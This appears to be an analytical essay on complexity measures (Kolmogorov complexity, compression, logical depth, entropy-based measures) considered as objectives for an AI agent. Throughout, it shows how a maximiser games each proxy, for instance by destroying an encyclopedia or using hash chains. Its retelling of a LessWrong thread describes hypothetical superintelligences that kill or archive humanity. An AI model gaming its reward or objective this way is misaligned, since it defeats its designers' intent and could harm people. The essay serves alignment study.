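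Under these assumptions, de Blanc proves that the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. He constructs a series of environments whose utilities grow at least as fast as a Busy Beaver function. Their probabilities don't shrink fast enough to compensate, because they have computable lower bounds, and the Busy Beaver function exceeds the reciprocals of those bounds infinitely often. Infinitely many terms of the sum (probability multiplied by utility) are therefore at least 1. If the utility is also computably unbounded from below, infinitely many terms are at most -1, and the expectation is undefined.

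Solomonoff's prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program. For the hypotheses that the agent's storage will end up holding the output of one of the record programs above, the 34-bit program contributes about 0.00002 bits to the expected score (327,686 divided by 2³⁴), the 35-bit program about 1,100 bits and the 36-bit program about 8 × 10⁶⁶ bits. Each hypothesis needs some further bits to connect the output to the storage, but that reduces all the contributions by the same factor.

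De Blanc's third assumption holds for the compression utility whenever the possible length of the stored data is unlimited. Suppose the agent's perceptions consist of the contents of its storage followed by an end marker. An algorithm can't compute K in general, but it can recognise a string of n zeros and compute a lower bound of n − log₂ n − c on its score, which grows without limit as n increases. De Blanc suggests an uncomputable utility as one way to avoid his result, but the compression utility is uncomputable and still satisfies the assumption, which requires only computable lower bounds.

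The utility is bounded below, however. Since K(x) ≤ |x| + c, no string scores less than −c. (If programs have to mark their own ends, this bound holds when the length is supplied as a separate input, as in Vereshchagin and Shen's formula.) The expected score is therefore plus infinity rather than undefined. This still doesn't help the agent choose, because wiping the drive, keeping the encyclopedia and doing nothing all have the same infinite expected score.

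The assumption about perceptions fits less well. De Blanc calls it perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper, and compares it to supposing that a person cares about their perception of their family and not about the family. An agent that cares only about its perceptions needs only a screen that shows zeros. But the sum over record programs is also infinite when utility depends on the actual contents of the storage, provided that the agent gives hypotheses about those contents roughly the weights that Solomonoff's method assigns.

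The assumption about probabilities fails if the agent is certain that it has only one gigabyte of storage. The score then can't exceed eight billion, so the expectation is finite. But if the agent gives even a one-in-a-trillion chance to unlimited storage and spreads that chance over all computable hypotheses, the expectation is still infinite, because a trillionth of an infinite sum is infinite.

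De Blanc adds that a utility equal to Kolmogorov complexity would be unbounded and yet have a finite expectation. This is true in his own example, where the i-th program in a list has a weight of 2^(−i). That program is about log₂ i bits long, so its output has a K of roughly that size at most, and the sum of 2^(−i) log₂ i is finite. But the expectation is infinite under Solomonoff's weights, which fall much more slowly. Under them, each whole number n has a probability of at least some constant times 1/(n (log n)²), and a number drawn with probabilities of that form takes infinitely many bits to specify on average. So the complexity agent can have a finite expectation if its probabilities fall steeply enough, but no probabilities that meet de Blanc's first condition are steep enough for the compression agent to have one.

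He considers a bounded utility perhaps the simplest remedy. A compression score of s bits could be converted to s/(s + 8 billion), which never reaches 1. This makes every expectation finite but leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. If K(enwik9) equals the prize record, the encyclopedia scores 0.47 and a drive of zeros scores 0.50. Adding a drive of zeros to each raises the scores to 0.65 and 0.67.

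## What does the agent build when complexity can only be estimated?

No algorithm computes K for every string, so an agent that values complexity can't calculate its own score, and nobody else can check it. A designer who wants a computable reward has to replace K with a real compression program, which gives the digits of pi the same score as noise.

### Berry's paradox

The proof that K is uncomputable adapts Berry's paradox, an old puzzle about language. *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010) states the paradox using the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". The phrase has ten words, so it defines a number that, by definition, can't be defined in under eleven. In English, the contradiction can be blamed on the vague word "definable", but K replaces that word with an exact notion.

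Suppose that a program of one megabyte, or eight million bits, could compute K. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* places such a program inside a larger one, which goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose K exceeds some number B, say one billion. The larger program needs the eight million bits, about 61 more to record B, and a fixed amount of code for the search. So a program of little more than eight million bits prints a string whose K is above a billion, which contradicts the definition of K. A longer program for K would fail in the same way, because recording B takes only about 2 log₂ B bits, so we can always choose a B larger than the whole program's length in bits.

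An algorithm can still approach K from above. It runs every program shorter than x for a thousand steps, then a million, then a billion, and keeps the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate never rises, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* shows that it eventually reaches K(x) exactly. But nobody can tell when it has reached K(x), because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can determine whether that program will ever print x and stop. The shrinking archives of the Wikipedia text are also estimates from above, but people found them through ingenuity instead of exhaustive search.

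K cannot be approximated from below in a similar way. If an algorithm's estimates never exceed K, they all stay under some fixed number, however long and irregular the strings become.

The missing information is a single number, the count of strings whose complexity is at most m. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) considers the task of computing this count. With it, the agent could run all programs of up to m bits side by side until they had printed that many different strings, and every other string must have a K above m. But the count can take up to m + 1 bits to write down, so to certify noise on the one-gigabyte drive, the agent would need a number about as long as the drive's contents.

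### Proofs of complexity

Gregory Chaitin used the paradox to derive a limit on mathematical proof. For any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x. L depends on the theory and on the choice of universal computer.

We can see why by writing a program that generates the theory's theorems one after another until it reaches one of the form "K(x) > L", then prints that x. The program contains the theory's axioms and rules, plus about log₂ L bits for the number L. Once L is larger than the program's length in bits, the program can never find such a theorem. If it did, it would print a string whose K is less than L, and the theorem would be false.

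*Randomness* points out that K(x) > L is true of infinitely many strings but can't be proved for any of them. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* roughly estimates that L is at most about 100,000 bits for most natural theories and computers. If we toss a coin a million times, the chance that the result has a K of 100,000 or less is about one in 2^900,000, yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove that its K is more than 100,000.

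The limit also applies to the encyclopedia file, enwik9. If the estimated limit of 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) is right, set theory cannot rule out a 13-kilobyte program that prints the whole file. No one seriously expects such a program to exist, and the smallest known program for enwik9 takes about 89 megabytes.

Extra axioms don't help much. After tossing the coins, the agent could make its theory prove that the string has a K above 7.9 billion by adding that statement as an axiom. But the axiom would contain the string, so it would take up eight billion bits, and it would assume what the agent wanted to prove.

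The theory can prove, by the counting argument, that most fillings of the drive are noise, but it can't identify a specific one. Calculation can't either, since *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) reports that no algorithm can take a theory and compute a string whose complexity exceeds the theory's limit. Coin flips easily produce such strings but provide no way to verify them.

The agent with the compression utility can prove a lower bound on its score. After filling its drive with zeros, it can give an inspector the loop that prints them, which is about 133 bits long on the earlier assumptions. The inspector can run the loop, compare the output with the drive and confirm that the score is at least 7,999,999,867 bits. The agent with the complexity utility has no comparable proof to offer. If an inspector tried every known compressor on its drive and none saved a byte, that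 would show only that those compressors can't shorten the string. The inspector would learn more by watching the agent toss the coins, because the probability calculation depends on how the string was produced.

Even the compression agent cannot prove that erasing the encyclopedia gains it more than about 100,000 bits. It can still erase the text with confidence, because the zeros that replace it come within a small constant of the best possible score.

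### Compressor proxies

People usually estimate K by compressing a file and measuring the size of the result. On ordinary repetition, the estimate can be quite accurate. Olifer made 1,024-byte files in which half the bits were random and the other half were always ones. Each file held 512 bytes of random data, and gzip compressed them to 520 bytes on average. It compressed files made of a repeated four-byte pattern to about 43 bytes.

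The estimate is less accurate when the pattern is less suited to gzip. One of Olifer's files had 8,192 bits, with 349 ones in random positions and zeros everywhere else. Its position in a list of all such arrangements can be written in a little over 2,000 bits, but gzip used 3,328.

The estimate fails completely for pi. In *Estimating the Algorithmic Complexity of Stock Markets*, Brandouy, Delahaye and Ma (2015) ran compressors on a series derived from the decimals of pi and on random-looking values generated with the statistics program R. The compressors shortened neither file.

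| File | Measured by | Bytes before | Bytes after gzip | Does a short program print it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Olifer | 1,024 | 35 | yes |
| Series derived from pi | Brandouy and colleagues | about 12,500 | 12,566 | yes |
| Values generated in R | Brandouy and colleagues | 32,000 | 32,073 | yes |
| Random bits | Olifer | 1,024 | 1,053 | no |

(If the bits in the last row came from a software generator, the answer there is "yes" as well, and gzip would give the same file size.)

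Gzip can't compress the binary digits of pi because it works by finding recently repeated byte sequences and giving short codes to common symbols, and these digits have no useful repetition or unusually common bytes. A text file of pi's decimal digits does shrink, because it uses eight bits per digit when about 3.3 are enough, but a text file of random digits shrinks just as much.

*Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip* (2003) tests the method on a larger scale, using a pseudorandom generator written for the test that printed 100 million characters, each a 0 or a 1. The generator and its seed took up 15,574 bytes, or 15,578 with the instruction to stop after 100 million characters. The compressed file and its unpacking program took up 15,949,691 bytes, so the estimate was about a thousand times too high.

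Suppose the designer rewards the agent for the size of the gzip archive. The encyclopedia's archive is about 2.6 billion bits. The binary digits of pi produce an archive of about eight billion bits, although their K is only a few thousand bits, and coin tosses produce one of the same size. The agent destroys the text as before, but the replacement need not be complex, as long as gzip cannot compress it. The agent will probably use the source that requires the fewest resources, and a few lines of code require fewer than a noise source.

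If the designer rewards the agent for the bits that gzip saves, pi scores nothing, but the zeros still win with nearly eight billion. This proxy therefore removes one degenerate maximiser of the compression utility and leaves the other in place. It can overstate the true saving by at most the length of the unpacking program, because an archive and that program together set an upper bound on K. If the designer rewards archive size instead, the proxy can greatly overstate complexity, and the agent can collect eight billion bits of reward for almost no complexity by writing digits of pi.

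A better estimator narrows the gap. *Lempel-Zip Complexity Reference* (2017) suggests running several compressors and keeping the smallest result. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, objects that common compressors do little more than count repetitions, and recommends searching for programs instead. His method runs trillions of small Turing machines and records how often they print each short string. A string that many machines print counts as simple, and the estimate for a long string combines the estimates for its pieces. Zenil reports that this method scores pi below the maximum. In the worst case, though, it does no better on long strings than an ordinary compressor. An agent can also exploit it, because it is still a fixed procedure.

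### Why a computable score has a simple winner

That weakness is general. Suppose that a program can list all the possible outcomes, that there are finitely many, and that another program can calculate the utility of each. One can then go through the list, calculate every utility and print the first outcome that reaches the highest value. Those instructions are themselves a description of the winner. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, states the result formally. Apart from small terms,

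K(best outcome) ≤ K(X) + K(f),

where K(X) is the length of the shortest program that lists the outcomes and K(f) the length of the shortest program that calculates the utility. If the utility is the number of ones in a string of n bits, for instance, the winner is a row of n ones.

Now let the utility be the size of the gzip archive, and let the outcomes be all the ways of filling the one-gigabyte drive. A program needs only a loop and the number eight billion to list them, and it can run gzip on each and output the first file with the highest score. If we allow 100 kilobytes for gzip, that file has a K of little more than 800,000 bits, about 0.01 per cent of the drive's capacity. The search would need 2^(8 billion) runs of gzip, but K does not count running time.

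Dingle uses the argument to explain why so many natural shapes are regular. He accepts that an optimum with a short program could look pseudorandom, but expects this to be uncommon in nature because ordinary physical objectives are unlikely to contain a universal computer. A compressor's file size, however, directly rewards the absence of visible pattern. Its first maximiser must have a short program but no pattern that gzip can detect, so it is a pseudorandom string.

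However, the argument applies only to the first maximiser. Other files may tie with it, and almost every possible file scores within a fraction of a per cent of it. Nearly all of these files are true noise. The proxy doesn't distinguish between tied files, so the result depends on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that breaks them at random will probably end up with noise, while one that takes the first maximiser on the list won't.

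The winner also need not be simple if either term on the right is large. Dingle mentions the problem of assigning n people to n jobs when a table lists how well each person suits each job. The table is part of the utility function, and if its entries follow no rule, the best assignment may not follow one either. The complexity can also come from the set of outcomes. If half of the drive already holds the results of coin tosses that the agent cannot overwrite, every available outcome has a K of about four billion bits or more.

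When the utility is K itself, the argument breaks down at the step where a program calculates the utility of each outcome, because no such program exists. It has to break down somewhere, since the string with the highest K is incompressible. If a program could calculate K, the search would print that string from a short description, and Berry's contradiction would follow. (The compression utility is just as uncomputable, but its best outcomes have short programs anyway.)

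A designer could try to avoid both problems by counting only programs that print x within a time limit, say a number of steps equal to the square of x's length. This time-bounded complexity is computable, because one can run every program shorter than x up to the limit. It also gives low scores to the digits of pi and to the output of any sufficiently fast generator. By Dingle's argument, the first string that maximises it still has a low K, but the short program for that string takes far longer than the limit.

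The difficulty is how long the calculation takes. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that a fast algorithm can calculate time-bounded complexity for all but a negligible fraction of strings only if one-way functions do not exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Private-key encryption requires such functions, and most cryptographers believe they exist, although no one has proved it. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) establishes a similar link for compressing strings almost as far as possible.

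If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators whose output no fast test can reliably tell from coin tosses. An agent could then fill the drive by expanding a secret seed of a few hundred bits, and an inspector with any realistic amount of computing power would credit it with eight billion bits of noise.

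## Can a formula that combines complexity and size exclude both outcomes?

The complexity utility fills the drive with noise and the compression utility fills it with zeros, so a designer might try adding the two, with positive weights a and b. The sum simplifies to

aK(x) + b(|x| − K(x)) = b|x| + (a − b)K(x).

On a drive of fixed size, b|x| is the same for all contents, so only the last term affects the ranking. If a is even slightly larger than b, the agent ranks contents as the complexity utility does and writes noise. If b is larger, it writes zeros. If the weights are equal, the encyclopedia gets the same score as any other contents. When storage can grow, each bit of noise adds about a to the score and each zero adds about b, so the agent keeps adding whichever is worth more.

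### The product

Multiplying the two utilities looks more promising:

K(x) × (|x| − K(x)).

Noise and a drive of zeros now both score badly, because noise makes the second factor, n − K, nearly zero, and the zeros make the first factor, K, only about 133 bits out of eight billion. If an n-bit string has a K of n/2 + d, the product is n²/4 − d², so strings score highest when K is half their length.

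On the one-gigabyte drive, half a gigabyte of random bytes followed by half a gigabyte of zeros scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 squared gigabytes, the maximum. The encyclopedia scores about 0.10 if its K equals the Hutter Prize record, and about 0.08 if its K is 89 megabytes, the size of the smallest known program. The agent can therefore more than double its score by replacing the encyclopedia with those random bytes and zeros.

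The agent could also raise K to half a gigabyte by overwriting only about 45 per cent of the text with noise and leaving the rest readable, if the articles are all about equally compressible. With a second drive, it could keep the entire encyclopedia and reach the two-drive maximum of 1.00 by filling the new drive with roughly 900 megabytes of noise and some zeros. But it would also score 1.00 if it deleted the encyclopedia and filled one drive with noise and the other with zeros.

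The two-drive maximum is four times the one-drive maximum, so an agent with unlimited storage has no best choice here either. Dividing the product by |x|² solves that problem by capping the score at 1/4 at any size. But the division doesn't change the ranking of strings of equal length, so a string that is half noise and half zeros still scores highest.

### Noise plus filler

The same trick defeats almost any formula F that scores a string by its complexity and length alone. Toss a coin k times, write down the results, add n − k zeros and call the resulting n-bit string z. A program can print z by quoting the k tosses and then adding zeros until it has printed n bits, so

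K(z) ≤ k + 2 log₂ n + c,

where 2 log₂ n bits are enough to write n in a form that marks its own end. In the other direction, the counting argument again puts K(z) at k − 20 or more with probability above 99.9999 per cent. On the one-gigabyte drive, then, K(z) almost certainly matches k to within about 66 bits plus a constant, whatever k the agent chooses between zero and eight billion.

Let y be the n-bit string the designer wants, such as a library or the record of a civilisation, and suppose it has the highest F of any n-bit string. Set k to K(y), or to n if K(y) is slightly larger than n. Since z has the same length as y and almost the same K, F(y) can exceed F(z) only by as much as F changes when K changes by a few dozen bits.

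The argument therefore needs a smoothness condition. Suppose that, at a fixed length, changing K by one bit never changes F by more than some amount L. Then, with the same probability as before,

F(z) ≥ F(y) − L(2 log₂ n + c + 20).

If the last term is small compared with the differences in score that the designer cares about, noise plus filler is practically as good as the best string. For the product, L is at most n. If we allow 100 bits for the bracket, the loss is at most 100n out of a maximum of n²/4, or one part in 20 million. The actual loss is far smaller because the product is flat at its peak. The agent doesn't need to know y or compute any K. It finds the k that maximises F(k, n), then tosses a coin to produce the noise.

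A formula that gives a reward only when K is divisible by 1,000, or only when K has one exact value, would break the condition. But changing the universal computer can shift K by a bounded amount that differs from string to string, so these formulas would reward different strings on different computers. To avoid that, a designer has to use a formula whose value barely changes when K changes slightly. A formula with a threshold, such as one that rewards any K above four billion bits, breaks the condition only at the threshold, and the agent can clear the threshold by tossing the coin a few hundred extra times.

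The ratio |x|/K also violates the condition when K is very small, because changing K by one bit then changes the score by almost one per cent. The highest-scoring strings in that range are trivially regular anyway.

The zeros don't have to come at the end. Bennett's *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (2018) describes strings in which zeros alternate with random bits, and calls them "trivial semi-orderly sequences". They score low on his own measure, logical depth, which depends on how long short programs take to produce a string. A formula in K and |x| doesn't depend on running time, or on anything else that separates these strings from a book.

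### Measures that peak between order and disorder

Physicists have argued since the 1990s about similar formulas that use Shannon entropy instead of K. Entropy is calculated from a list of possible states and their probabilities. If that list has a short description, the entropy roughly equals the average K of the states, as with Zurek's gas.

In 1995 López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet, in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, started from the observation that physicists regard both a perfect crystal and an ideal gas as simple. For a system with N possible states, they defined

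C = H × D, where D = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)².

H is the entropy and D, the "disequilibrium", measures how far the probabilities pᵢ are from being equal. C is near zero for a crystal because a crystal is almost certain to be in one state, which makes H near zero. For a gas, which is equally likely to be in any of its states, D is zero and so is C.

With two states, C depends only on the entropy H, and it peaks when the probabilities are about 0.11 and 0.89. With more states, distributions with the same entropy can have different values of C. For example, if two states in a four-state system have probability 1/2 each, H is one bit and C is 0.25. If one state has probability 0.811 and the other three share the rest equally, H is again one bit, but C is 0.42.

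The second arrangement has the highest C possible for that entropy. López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet (2010), in a book chapter also called *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, show that, for any given H, C is highest when one state dominates and all the others are equally likely. Near equilibrium, they approximate C by a multiple of H(H_max − H), the entropy version of the product formula, so even this measure is almost a function of entropy alone there.

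*Measures of Statistical Complexity* (Feldman and Crutchfield, 1998) cites a calculation of the overall maximum. As N grows, the distribution that reaches it tends towards giving one state a probability of 2/3 and spreading the remaining 1/3 evenly over the others. If H is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the dominant state has probability p, then for large N, H is close to 1 − p and D is close to p². Their product is therefore close to p²(1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/27.

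Suppose we score the agent on the C of the probabilities with which it leaves different contents on the drive. Noise plus filler now does badly, because it makes 2^k outcomes equally likely and D is then almost zero. But the agent can still score well by filling the drive with zeros with probability 2/3 and with coin tosses with probability 1/3, so the drive always ends up holding one of the two things the formula was supposed to exclude. Making the encyclopedia the dominant state instead would give the same score, since swapping the probabilities of two states leaves H and D unchanged. Keeping the encyclopedia with certainty would score zero.

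In the preprint *A Unified Discrete and Continuous Theory of Core–Halo Complexity Maximizers*, Sharma (2026) studies a generalised measure that combines Shannon's entropy with Rényi's, a family of entropies that give more or less weight to the likelier states. This measure isn't a function of Shannon entropy alone either, and the distribution that maximises it also has one dominant state, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the others. Sharma presents this "core–halo" pattern as a universal form of organisation. An agent that used the measure to choose what to put on a drive would randomise between one fixed file and noise.

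Feldman and Crutchfield's own objection is to how C changes with size. As a system gets larger, H usually grows in proportion, but D can never exceed 1 and in many systems shrinks exponentially. For a row of independent biased coins, each with a 25 per cent chance of heads, their formula gives a C of 0.29 for three coins, 0.21 for six and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a hundred. They think independent coins should have no complexity or, failing that, that six should have twice as much as three.

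They then try a repair, replacing D with the relative entropy between the actual probabilities and equal ones. For a string of L bits this is L − H, so the repaired measure is

H × (L − H),

which is the product formula with entropy in place of K. Dividing by L² gives h(1 − h), where h is the entropy per bit. Feldman and Crutchfield reject their own repair as "over-universal", because it is a function of entropy alone. A paramagnet, whose atoms point up or down independently of one another, can get the same score as a magnet at its critical point, where the atoms influence each other over enormous distances.

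### The dispute over disorder

In 1999 Shiner, Davison and Landsberg proposed a more flexible formula,

Γ = Δ^α (1 − Δ)^β,

where Δ, the "disorder", is the entropy divided by its maximum, and α and β are constants. As *Comparison of SDL and LMC measures of complexity* explains, Γ rises with disorder if β is zero and with order if α is zero. If both constants are positive, it peaks in between, at Δ = α/(α + β).

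A designer can put the peak anywhere by choosing the constants. If we use K/|x| as the disorder of the drive's contents, then α = 1 and β = 8 put the peak at 1/9, which is almost exactly the encyclopedia's disorder if its K equals the Hutter Prize record. The encyclopedia then scores close to the maximum, but so does 111 megabytes of noise followed by 889 megabytes of zeros. The designer also has to know K to choose the right constants. If K is actually 89 megabytes, the agent can raise its score by about 2.6 per cent by overwriting some 24 megabytes of the text with noise.

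Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (1999), in *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, repeat the objection that Γ is over-universal, because all systems with the same Δ get the same Γ. They also take the maximum entropy to be the entropy at equilibrium. Γ is then zero for every system at equilibrium, including liquid crystals and magnets at their critical point, which have plenty of structure. A paramagnet pumped out of equilibrium gets a positive Γ, although its atoms are still uncorrelated.

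In *Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, Shiner and colleagues answer that the right maximum entropy depends on the question. One can compare a magnet with a system whose states are all equally likely, or with a paramagnet of the same overall magnetisation, so a system at equilibrium need not score zero. For the pumped paramagnet, they would hold the magnetisation fixed, which makes its entropy the maximum and its Γ zero. They concede that Γ is always the same function of Δ, but call this objection "rather superficial" because Γ computed from one kind of disorder can vary in different ways with another kind. They do not claim that the formula is universal, and recommend it mainly because it needs less information about a system than its rivals.

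That is a fair defence of Γ as a measuring tool, but it doesn't help a designer, who has to fix one maximum entropy before the agent starts work. Γ then depends only on the entropy, and the agent can match any entropy exactly by choosing the number of coin tosses.

Later work has mostly supported the critics. In *Comment on the Shiner-Davison-Landsberg Measure*, Stoop, Kern and colleagues (2005) find that Γ can be the same for dynamical systems that behave quite differently, and that adjusting α and β doesn't fix this. They propose integrating over a system's whole spectrum of fluctuations instead. *Towards a Universal Measure of Complexity* (2020) nevertheless returns to a function of entropy alone that is zero at both minimum and maximum entropy. In *Failure of LMC statistical complexity in identifying structural order in the XY model*, Zamora (2025) tests the 1995 measure on a simulated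 two-dimensional magnet and finds that it misses the structural order.

López-Ruiz and colleagues successfully applied the 1995 measure, C, to the logistic map, a simple equation that can behave regularly or chaotically depending on one parameter. C climbed steeply as the parameter approached a point where chaos gives way to a repeating cycle, and dropped to zero once the cycle began. But the equation limited which sequences were measured, and an agent that can write any string is not limited in this way.

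Feldman and Crutchfield prefer a measure called excess entropy, the information one half of an infinitely long pattern carries about the other half. It is zero for coin tosses and for a constant pattern, but it doesn't depend on entropy alone. Patterns that repeat every P symbols all have zero entropy per symbol, but their excess entropy is log₂ P bits. On a finite drive, the nearest equivalent is the information the two halves share. An agent rewarded for that would fill the first half with coin tosses and copy them into the second.

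## Do measures of structure have better maximisers?

Half a gigabyte of noise followed by half a gigabyte of zeros can have the same length and Kolmogorov complexity as a book, so a score that separates them has to depend on something else. Two older proposals use other properties of the shortest program. Logical depth is the time the program takes to run. Sophistication is the length of the part that describes a pattern, leaving out the part that records chance details. Noise, zeros and mixtures of the two score low on both measures, but libraries and living things still don't get the highest scores.

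### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 to measure the work that went into producing an object. Given an allowance of s bits, the depth D(x) of a string x is the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most K(x) + s bits long. The definition needs the allowance because a program a few bits longer than the shortest may be enormously faster. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) calls this problem brittleness.

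A loop prints n zeros in about n steps. A program that stores n coin tosses and prints them also takes about n steps, and for noise no program is much shorter. For noise plus filler, the program prints the stored tosses and then runs the loop. Its length exceeds K by perhaps 100 bits, so with an allowance of 200 bits the depth is again about n, or eight billion steps for the one-gigabyte drive. The digits of pi are also shallow if the allowance is a few kilobytes, enough to include a fast multiplication routine.

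Bennett's slow growth law states that no fast process can turn a shallow string into a deep one. Suppose a short program f turns x into y in t steps, and another short program turns y back into x. We can print y in D(x) + t steps by running a fast, near-shortest program for x and then running f. K(x) and K(y) are nearly equal, because a short program converts each string into the other, so the combined program is also near-shortest for y if we raise the allowance slightly. The depth of y is therefore at most about D(x) + t. Bennett also proved the law for irreversible changes, using a slightly different definition in which the program itself must be nearly incompressible. A process that tosses coins might produce a deep string by luck, but the chance halves with each bit added to the allowance.

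This makes depth hard to fake. A noise source can bring the drive's K close to the maximum in eight seconds, but an agent that starts with a blank drive and computes for a trillion steps can't give the drive a depth much greater than a trillion.

However, the agent can spend those steps on anything. For example, it could use a hash function, which scrambles a number so thoroughly that no one knows how to predict the output without running the function. Starting from zero, the agent applies a hash function with 256-bit outputs a million times, writes down the result, and repeats the process from that result until the drive is full. The drive then holds 31.25 million results, which take about five weeks to compute at ten million hashes a second. A short program can print all of them, but only by repeating some 31 trillion hashes. A longer program could store some of the results and skip the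 hashes leading to them, but each stored result would add 256 bits. Even with an allowance of a million bits, the program could store only about 3,900 results and would still have to compute more than 99.98 per cent of the hashes.

So the drive is deep if the hash function has no shortcut, which nobody has proved of any hash function. The drive's contents look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

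The agent could also write out answers to hard problems. One example from the 2014 forum discussion below is a string whose i-th bit records whether the i-th satisfiability problem has a solution. Solving such a problem means finding out whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, and the known general methods take exponential time. A table showing which programs eventually halt is deeper still. A table of 2^m entries has a K of little more than m bits, because if we know how many of its programs halt, we can run them all until that many have stopped. But we have to wait for the slowest of the programs that halt. Bennett proved that, for any time limit an algorithm can compute, every sufficiently long table of this kind has a depth above the limit.

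Bennett contrasted this table with Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal computer halts when its program consists of coin tosses. The first m bits of Ω determine which programs of up to m bits halt, but these bits are incompressible, so a program can only print them verbatim, which makes Ω shallow. An agent rewarded for depth would replace this compact record with the long table.

It's harder to say whether the agent would erase the encyclopedia, because nobody knows how long the near-shortest programs for the text would run. The text would be deep if those programs had to re-enact the billions of years of evolution and several thousand years of culture that produced it. But if chance events shaped that history, a program that re-enacted it would have to contain their outcomes and would be far longer than the compressed text. The near-shortest programs may look more like excellent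 compressors.

Aaronson and colleagues also object that short, fast programs can generate patterns that most people would call complex. Bennett uses cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple local rules, as examples of self-organisation. An automaton such as Conway's Game of Life can quickly fill a grid with intricate moving shapes, and the result is then shallow in Bennett's sense.

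### A depth objective for a superintelligence

After a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI risk, wondered what an all-powerful machine should optimise. The contributor's post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, describes a "supercontroller", a machine arbitrarily good at maximising any function it is given. The contributor wanted an abstract function that would lead the machine to preserve human history and let that history continue.

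Let u be a description of the universe at some future time and h a description of humanity now. The author feared that a machine maximising D(u) alone would turn people into better computers. The first proposal therefore used relative depth, D(u|h), which is the depth of u when programs get h as free input:

f(u) = D(u|h) / D(u).

The ratio, which the author believed always lay between 0 and 1, tends to be lower for futures that build on human achievements, although the author expected it to favour them. If a future owes nothing to humanity, knowing h saves no time, so D(u|h) equals D(u) and the ratio is 1. If the future continues human history, h supplies work already done and the ratio falls.

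A commenter, Manfred, asked why the machine shouldn't overwrite a human brain with a program that solves satisfiability problems, or make the brain's neurons fire in a pattern that encodes the running times of Turing machines. The author replied that such computations would raise D(u), the denominator, and so lower the score. The discussion then turned to people forced to act as parts of a giant computer, whose work might look deep relative to humanity but simple relative to physics. The author thought the formula would give a higher score to a world where everyone made art about the human condition, but then began to doubt whether the mathematics supported this.

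Another objection relies on the one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher that combines a message with an equally long string of random bits. Suppose that h contains such a string r, as any detailed physical record of humanity would, and that the machine uses r to encrypt the results of a very long computation. Without h, the encrypted text is noise, so D(u) is small. With h, a short program can reproduce the text by redoing the computation and encrypting the results again, but this takes a very long time. Quoting the text directly would take far too many bits. D(u|h) is therefore enormous, and the ratio is not capped near 1. The machine can raise its score without limit by filling space with what looks like random noise.

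The author conceded that something was seriously wrong with the formulas but argued that humanity, unlike a random pad, is itself deep. That is no defence, because a string can be deep and still contain a long random stretch. During the discussion the author tried (D(h) + D(u|h)) / D(u), considered simply minimising D(u|h), and worried that this would flatten the globe into something shallow. The last suggestion was a difference, which became the objective of a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

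g(u) = D(u) − D(u|h).

This formula rewards futures that would take a long time to compute from scratch but much less time starting from humanity. The post compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life has carried on for a couple of thousand years, so h gives a head start and D(u|h) is low. In the other, crystals cover the Earth and produce self-replicating machines, so h doesn't help and g is about zero. The author claimed only that a machine maximising g would not wipe out humanity, not that it would produce a utopia. A variant, g*, replaces the fastest running time with a weighted average over programs, so that slower processes such as moral reflection would count too.

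An inequality that the author had given in the first discussion puts a ceiling on g. Roughly, for any deep string w, D(x|w) is greater than D(x) − D(w). If w is h and x is u, then

g(u) = D(u) − D(u|h) < D(h).

The future can't contribute more than humanity has already contributed. A universe that contains an exact archive of h, and nothing else of any depth, already comes close to this ceiling, because D(u) is then about D(h) and D(u|h) is only the time it takes to copy the archive. The machine would gain almost nothing by letting anyone live. One commenter on the first post had described this outcome, in which robots scan everyone's brain, store the data in a secure facility and kill the people. Another asked about people kept in stasis while the machine heated the Moon. The author correctly answered that heat raises entropy, not depth, but a universe with humanity in stasis still scores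 about D(h).

A further reply to the second post predicted that the machine would take h, hash it repeatedly and tile the universe with the output. The author objected that identical tiles would limit the depth, and was told that the machine would keep hashing instead. If h is the seed, computing the hashes takes the same time with or without h, and only the time needed to produce h differs. So g is again approximately D(h), and by the author's own inequality the formula gives nearly the same value to hashing, an archive and a flourishing civilisation.

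Another objection concerned scale. One commenter noted that microscopic facts such as temperature dominate physical entropy, and expected some equally irrelevant detail to dominate g. Physics and brains are also inefficient ways to compute, so the fastest program for a given state would probably bypass both. The author replied that h would shift the focus to larger features, and that one could measure depth on a universal computer that simulates physics. Heat itself is not a problem, since the exact state of a hot gas is noise and therefore shallow. But neither reply stops the machine from preferring computation at the scale of molecules.

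Commenters also pointed out that the proposal depended almost entirely on h. Anyone who could specify humanity well enough to define g could tell the machine directly to keep humanity in existence. The author hoped that a thorough record of everything that might matter would be easier to produce than a definition of what does matter.

### Sophistication

Sophistication credits only the pattern in a string, however long the string takes to compute. Moshe Koppel defined it in 1988, following an idea of Kolmogorov's. Think of a description of x in two parts. The first describes a finite set S that contains x, called a model, and the second picks x out of the set, which takes log₂|S| bits. If K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and halts, the sophistication of x with an allowance of c bits is

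soph(x) = the smallest K(S) for which K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

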